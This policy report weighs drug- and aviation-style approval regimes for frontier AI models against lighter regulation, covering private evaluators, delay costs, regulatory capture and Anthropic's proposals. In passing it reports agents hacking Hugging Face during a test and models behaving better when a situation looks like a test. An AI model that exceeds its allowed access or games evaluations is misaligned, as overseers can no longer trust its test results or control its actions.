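The best part of aviation regulation to copy may be its accident investigations. In the United States, crashes are investigated by the National Transportation Safety Board, which is separate from the FAA and can criticise it as well as the manufacturer. Drug regulators often have to work from scattered reports of side effects that may have another cause, whereas an AI investigator with access to a model's records could often reconstruct what happened. The Ada Lovelace Institute credits aviation's incident monitoring with helping to reduce the risk of death by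 83% between 1998 and 2008, though better aircraft and training probably contributed too.

Approval is slow in aviation too. In *Congress Seeks to Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification*, Inman, Fischer and colleagues (2026) report that new kinds of aircraft, such as electric ones that take off vertically, have historically taken years to certify. Engineers can calculate how much load a wing will bear before they build it, but AI developers have no comparable theory for predicting when a model will fail.

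### Licensed private evaluators

Private evaluators could address two other weaknesses of the drug model, government's shortage of experts and its slow rule-making. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* considers running compulsory vetting through either CAISI or independent organisations. These organisations would resemble the licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act.

*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes a single industry-funded body instead. It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for US brokers under a government agency's supervision. Google has backed a similar structure for AI. Such a body could pay engineers about $1 million a year, which Thomas takes as the going rate. Congress doesn't let civil servants earn that much. The body would test AI models meant only for internal use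 as well as those for sale. If it failed to write a rule that the government asked for, the government could impose its own.

Evaluators may go easy on the companies that pay them, because a strict firm could lose business if developers can choose among several. Thomas would fund the body through a levy on providers of computing power, so that no single developer could threaten its income, and would give independent members a majority on its board. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* says the government must approve any private evaluators and keep the power to act when they fail. Evaluators also need a legal right to see the model, since they can't assess what a company hides.

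### Would a gate hold up the whole economy?

Delaying a frontier model affects everyone who would have used it, whereas delaying a drug affects people with one disease. This is the main objection in *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a reply to Kevin Hassett's suggestion that models be "proven safe" like drugs. Its example is propranolol, a heart drug that the FDA approved in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe. The FDA did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. The paper warns that holding back a frontier model could slow medical research, cybersecurity and many other fields at once.

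The FDA's pace would be unworkable for frontier models. Its median review takes 9.6 months, and AI models reportedly often last only 10 to 15 months. A 9.6-month review would use up about 80% of a 12-month life, compared with about 8% for a 30-day review. Some developers release models only weeks apart, so a regulator would have to let minor versions through and concentrate on models with substantially greater abilities.

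The comparison with propranolol overstates the cost of a short delay, because people can keep using the previous model while they wait and lose only the new model's added value. Suppose that added value is $1 billion a month. A 30-day gate would then cost about $1 billion, and would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. A 9.6-month review would have to reduce that chance by almost one percentage point. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but on these assumptions a short gate is much easier to justify than a long one.

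Delaying every model's release by a month would leave users a month behind but wouldn't slow the rate of progress, as long as the company could keep developing the next model. Requiring approval before developers use a model internally could slow progress, because they increasingly use their newest models to build better ones.

### Large companies and political favour

Approval can protect established companies from competition. The same critics argue that big firms can pay for lawyers and withstand long delays, while start-ups, universities and open-source developers can't. The AI Now Institute agrees that regulatory hurdles have reduced competition among drug companies. The problem should be smaller if approval is required only for very expensive models. At the rental price used earlier, training a model above the US threshold costs about $140 million, so a $5 million approval process would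 add less than 4%. The Ada Lovelace Institute also suggests lighter requirements for companies with few users. But exempting small developers is risky because a small company could still build a dangerous model.

Regulators can also become too close to the companies they oversee. The Ada Lovelace Institute notes that the consulting firm McKinsey advised the FDA on opioid policy while opioid makers were paying it to help sell their drugs. AI regulators would be especially vulnerable to this because most of the experts work for the developers or hope to. Paying evaluators well and banning conflicts of interest would help, though a strict ban would leave fewer people to hire.

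Political favouritism may be harder to prevent. An official who can block a model could use that power to punish a critic or help a friend. Amodei, whose company would need approval under such a system, wants the law to limit the power to his four areas and guard against arbitrary decisions. Thomas argues that formal independence no longer protects an agency, because the president can now remove its leaders at will. Thomas's proposal relies on the private body's board instead. Published tests, written reasons, deadlines and a quick appeal to a court would make abuse easier to expose. Anthropic had little of this when it received the export control directive in June, so a well-designed approval process could be less arbitrary than having no formal process.

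The critics also see a constitutional problem, because models produce speech and the First Amendment restricts the government's power to block speech in advance. The AI Now Institute lists this as an unresolved question. An approval requirement limited to weapons and cyberattacks would probably be easier to defend in court than one that covered everything a model might write.

### How safe is safe enough?

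The critics ask what "safe" means, who defines it and how long the proof would take. Existing proposals only partly address these questions. For example, *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines catastrophic risk with a minimum size for the harm and requires the risk to be "foreseeable and material". It sets no numerical limit on the probability, though a one-in-a-million chance could call for a very different decision from a one-in-a-hundred chance.

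The FDA weighs a drug's risks against its benefits, so it accepts side effects in a cancer drug that it would not accept in an acne cream. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, so a regulator can't weigh its risks against a single benefit. The regulator could instead set a limit for each danger and let the company meet it by restricting certain abilities, leaving the rest of the model available.

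A regulator could require that a new model add little to the danger from models already on the market. Testers can measure that increase more easily than the absolute chance of a catastrophe, and the rule avoids blocking a model for something its competitors already do. But if each model may be slightly more dangerous than the last, the total danger can grow without any model failing. A similar problem arises when the FDA clears each medical device for its resemblance to an earlier one. An AI regulator could avoid this by comparing every new model with a fixed baseline, such as what a novice can do with a search engine and no AI.

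## Should applications be freed while developers are held to stricter rules?

The best-known proposal to loosen rules on AI's uses while tightening those on its developers is *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026 by Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic. It proposes giving governments the power to block or reverse the release of a frontier model that fails outside tests for a few catastrophic dangers, and speeding up the approval of medicines that AI helps to create.

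Amodei previously wanted lighter rules for developers. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic favoured disclosure because nobody knew what form the dangers would take, and a detailed law might have missed the worst of them. Amodei says the company had seen this problem in its own voluntary policies, where requirements of little value could take up 95% of the compliance work. By June 2026, he thought the dangers were clear enough to test for.

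For "downstream applications", Amodei worries more that regulators will slow progress than that they will miss important risks. But he isn't asking to free every application. He discusses only medicine in detail, and under the summary that Anthropic published alongside his essay, states could still regulate child safety and consumer protection.

### Testing the premises

The proposal depends on four claims:

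1. AI's own dangers are new and develop quickly, so nobody has experience of handling them.
2. Existing regulators suit a slower pace of innovation and assume that new products often fail.
3. AI will make medicines safer and more effective.
4. AI will produce so many candidate medicines that they overload the system.

There is good evidence from computer security for the claim about new dangers. A month after the essay appeared, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face during a test that no sector regulator had reason to monitor. The evidence on biological weapons is less direct, and in June Amodei wrote only that biological risks "may soon follow".

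The claim that regulators are slow is partly right. Amodei says a drug typically takes seven to eight years to pass through "the regulatory pipeline", partly because regulators are pessimistic. That figure must include human trials, since the FDA's median review takes 9.6 months. Regulators affect the length of trials, and drugs with accelerated approval reached the market about three years sooner. But trials also take time because diseases progress slowly, hospitals negotiate contracts and patients are hard to find. Amodei has speculated in an interview that trials might take one year once AI designs better drugs. In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, Teslo calls this view flawed and argues that a lack of intelligence is rarely the biggest barrier.

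More effective drugs would need smaller trials. The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs a quarter as many. A trial of 1,200 people could shrink to 300, which would be much quicker to recruit. However, if half the patients in each trial receive the drug, the chance of missing a side effect that kills one in 1,000 would rise from 55% to 86%.

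Nobody yet knows whether AI makes medicines better. By mid-November 2026, the FDA had approved no drug discovered or designed with AI, and the reported success rates came from small samples. In the earlier example of approval based on a single trial, a far smaller share of the approved drugs were useless when half the candidates worked than when a tenth did. Regulators could therefore accept less proof once AI-designed drugs had a much better record in Phase 2. That record could get worse if cheaper design led companies to test weaker ideas.

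Dean Ball expects a surge in drug candidates to cause a record backlog at the FDA. Marginal Revolution's *AI and the FDA* (2025) quotes his prediction that a prominent drug start-up will threaten to move to a friendlier country, such as the United Arab Emirates. A surge would first reach hospitals and the FDA staff who review applications for human trials. If twice as many drugs entered human testing in 2027, most of the extra applications to sell them wouldn't arrive until the mid-2030s. That would give the FDA time to hire more reviewers, though it has recently lost many experienced ones.

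Some benefits of AI don't have to wait for new FDA approval. US doctors can prescribe a drug approved for one disease to treat others, so AI could help by finding new uses for old medicines. Marginal Revolution gives the example of dexamethasone, which still needed a trial for COVID but not a new approval, so doctors began prescribing it within hours of the good results.

### Do both demands follow from one rule?

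Both demands could be justified by a single rule that governments require approval where the worst outcome is enormous and irreversible, and keep waits short where regulators can spot and stop the harm. Anthropic (2026) took a similar approach in the Advanced AI Framework it released with the essay, choosing its four dangers partly because the harm would be "severe, difficult to reverse".

In the worked example near the start of this report, a one-year test was clearly worthwhile if a bad product would cause a one-off loss of 500. If regulators could stop the harm after two years, the test was only just worthwhile, and a slightly longer wait would have cancelled the gain. This supports keeping approval for medicines while removing unnecessary delay, but it doesn't by itself support accepting weaker evidence.

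The rule also doesn't divide products neatly into AI models and their applications. Doctors can't remove a gene therapy from a patient, and a live-virus vaccine that could spread would endanger people who never agreed to take it. Both call for more caution than a minor chatbot update that the company can undo in an hour.

Amodei's own argument relies more on experience. Society has long dealt with dangerous medicines but never with powerful AI. This inexperience would justify strict rules for developers now, but the justification would weaken as regulators learned to handle AI. An argument based on irreversible harm wouldn't weaken in the same way.

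Anthropic's business interests are another possible explanation. BioSpace's *AI Giant Anthropic Leans Into Life Sciences With $400M Coefficient Bio Catch* (2026) reports that Sanofi, Novo Nordisk and AbbVie use Claude, and that Anthropic was buying a biotechnology start-up with fewer than ten employees for around $400 million. Anthropic also has its own drug programmes, so it would gain directly from faster approval.

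Some details of Anthropic's proposals fit the rule better than they fit the company's interests. Its June framework would extend enforceable biosafety standards to privately funded research, which could impose costs on Anthropic's customers. The draft bill leaked in October fits the company's interests better, because it would have let the government block a model only by going to court. The framework had listed court action as one of several options, with a faster route for emergencies.

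Amodei also has personal reasons for wanting faster medical progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he describes losing his father to a disease that became curable a few years later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says he began his career as a biologist and joined the field of AI to speed up the search for treatments.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when companies bend regulation to serve themselves. Since at least October 2025, David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who now co-chairs the president's science and technology council, has accused Anthropic of seeking it. According to *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025), Sacks said that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark was concealing a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

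In August 2026, Sacks said a new regulator would be a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license American drivers. He warned that models would queue for approval while China imposed no such limits (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). His more specific objection to Amodei's November plan was that its fixed costs would suit big companies but wouldn't work for the many small custom models that businesses use (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

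In an August post on X, Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and help smaller competitors. He cited exemptions for small developers and stricter tests for frontier models. He also argued that fair institutions can spread power, much as courts protect vulnerable people better than mob justice does.

The June framework mostly supports Amodei's position on small custom models, because its tests of model size, revenue and spending would exempt most businesses that adapt a model for their own use.

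Sacks's point about fixed costs is stronger for a developer just above the framework's revenue threshold. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 4% of revenue from a company earning $500 million, but about 0.03% from Anthropic, whose revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August. Fees that rise with revenue could pay for much of the outside testing and reduce this difference.

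Amodei's record is some evidence that he is sincere. Ojha notes in *Dario's Treebeard Problem* that Amodei called for regulation when OpenAI was clearly ahead and still does now that Anthropic leads. But a sincere executive can still propose rules that favour his company. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but questions whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. On this view, the danger is that companies will write rules that are too easy on all of them.

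### The rival combinations

Another option is to regulate developers lightly and rely on sector rules. Diallo argues for using existing regulators, and the White House's 2026 recommendations to Congress also favoured them over a new AI rulemaking body. Sacks gives the best argument for leaving developers alone, though he relies more on liability than on sector regulators. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) quotes his view that Anthropic and OpenAI could slow down without anyone's permission. He argues that they already face huge lawsuits if their products enable a damaging cyberattack, and that customers avoid models that behave unpredictably.

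Liability is a stronger deterrent for Anthropic, which investors valued at $965 billion in May, than for a small company that couldn't pay damages. But an engineered pandemic could do more damage than any company could pay for, and the victims might never learn which model had helped the attacker. Sacks also objected to an approval process that would replace product liability. Anthropic's framework wouldn't replace it, because complying with the framework wouldn't protect a company from lawsuits.

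**Strict rules on both.** The Ada Lovelace Institute wants approval for general-purpose models and for some products built on them. Kahn, who doesn't discuss drug approval, argues more generally that safety rules and competition can coexist. San Francisco, for example, has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. Ramachandran (2025) told a US Senate committee that the FDA's more significant role is to shape innovation so that it benefits and protects patients. If so, lower standards would also change which drugs companies develop.

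Requiring both approvals need not cause much extra delay. A 30-day check on a frontier model would hardly delay a drug that takes more than a decade to develop. Treating every existing step in drug development as essential, including duplicate ethics reviews and tests that add nothing, would cause a longer delay.

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* favors light rules for both applications and developers. It blames the FDA's caution for an "invisible graveyard" of people who died waiting for good treatments. It notes that more than 1,000 patients and activists protested outside the FDA in 1988 to demand experimental AIDS treatments. For AI, it recommends voluntary testing, shared standards and rapid responses to specific threats.

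This argument is strongest when the person taking the risk also stands to benefit. A dying patient can agree to try an uncertain drug, but people can't consent to the risk that a stranger will use a model to start an epidemic. Accelerated approval, which the FDA created during the AIDS crisis, also offers a compromise.

### What could undermine Amodei's combination?

Some applications, such as biological design tools, are dangerous in themselves. These tools learn from data on proteins or genes and can be much smaller than frontier models. Training one with 10^23 operations, 1% of Anthropic's threshold of 10^25, would cost about $140,000 at the rental price used earlier. A university could build it without coming under the developer rules. The FDA would have no role unless someone wanted to test a resulting medicine on people.

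Anthropic's framework partly addresses this by requiring companies that make DNA to screen orders for known or predicted hazards and verify customers who request worrying sequences. This is a stricter rule on an application, and biotechnology companies would be subject to it even if the FDA approved their drugs faster. Screening is hardest for the designs that matter most, because a new toxin may not resemble any known one.

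Faster approval could also damage public trust. Ball expects that when the FDA clears its backlog, the president's opponents will call it reckless, and people's choice of medicines may become political. Amodei told his critics in August that the public's dislike of AI reflects a "crisis of trust", and that AI companies have yet to deliver their promised benefits. If regulators rushed the approval of an AI-designed drug and it killed patients, people might refuse good medicines too. Reforms that shorten waits without requiring less evidence carry much less of this risk.

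Developer rules may also turn out to be too weak. CSIS found that the strictest state bills had failed, while modest ones that mirrored what companies already did became law. VandeHei and Allen noted that eleven weeks after Amodei's September call for a slowdown, it had produced no new laws or real enforcement. The FDA had already made one main trial its default, so Amodei's proposals to loosen rules were advancing faster than his proposals to tighten them.

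New laws might not constrain companies much either. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi doubts that mandatory risk reports and tests would do much to restrain a company that chose to game them. He says Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy SB 53 and uses another for its real decisions. He also says companies have given outside evaluators less access than they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

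Weak rules for AI developers matter more for some applications than for others. A clinical trial tests a pill directly, whichever model designed it, so weak rules are no reason to keep duplicate ethics reviews. But software that prescribes medicine depends on its model every day. If nobody has properly examined that model, the FDA has good reason to be cautious about letting the software skip review.

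### How the two kinds of regulator could share information

A sector regulator may know little about the model inside a product. Epstein and Niazi say in the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work* that FDA reviewers should be able to see a model's training data, assumptions and ways of failing. A drug company that uses Claude can't supply all of this, because much of it belongs to Anthropic.

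Suppose a company wants to replace an animal study with a model's prediction of toxicity, and it tests the model on 50 past drugs. If the training data included the results for those drugs, the model might be repeating them instead of predicting toxicity, and only the developer can check what the training data included. Amodei's drug reforms may therefore depend on disclosures that developer rules can require.

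The FDA already lets suppliers submit confidential details of an ingredient or component in a "master file". Their customers can refer to the file in their own applications without seeing it. AI developers could do the same for a particular version of a model, and update the file whenever that version changed.

Under Anthropic's framework, some information from developers would go to other agencies. Companies would report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and the agency receiving the reports would share them with relevant parts of the federal government and national laboratories. A national AI safety institute would also warn operators of critical infrastructure when models reached new levels of hacking ability. The FDA would need a similar warning if evaluators found that a model behaved better when a situation looked like a test, because its results in medical tests might also be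 misleading.

Sector regulators should also send information to the AI regulator. Suppose six companies sell insulin software built on the same model, and after an update each product recommends two dangerous doses in a month. Two errors in one product might look like ordinary error. If every report named the model version, the FDA could see that all 12 errors came from the same update. It could tell the six companies to return to the previous version and ask the AI regulator to investigate the developer.

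Anthropic's definition of a critical safety incident probably wouldn't cover those 12 errors, because it focuses on catastrophic risk, stolen models and loss of control. Sector regulators would need a separate, lower threshold for reporting a fault that appears in several products. The AI regulator could tell them which versions are affected and what steps to take, while keeping secret any details that would help someone build a weapon.
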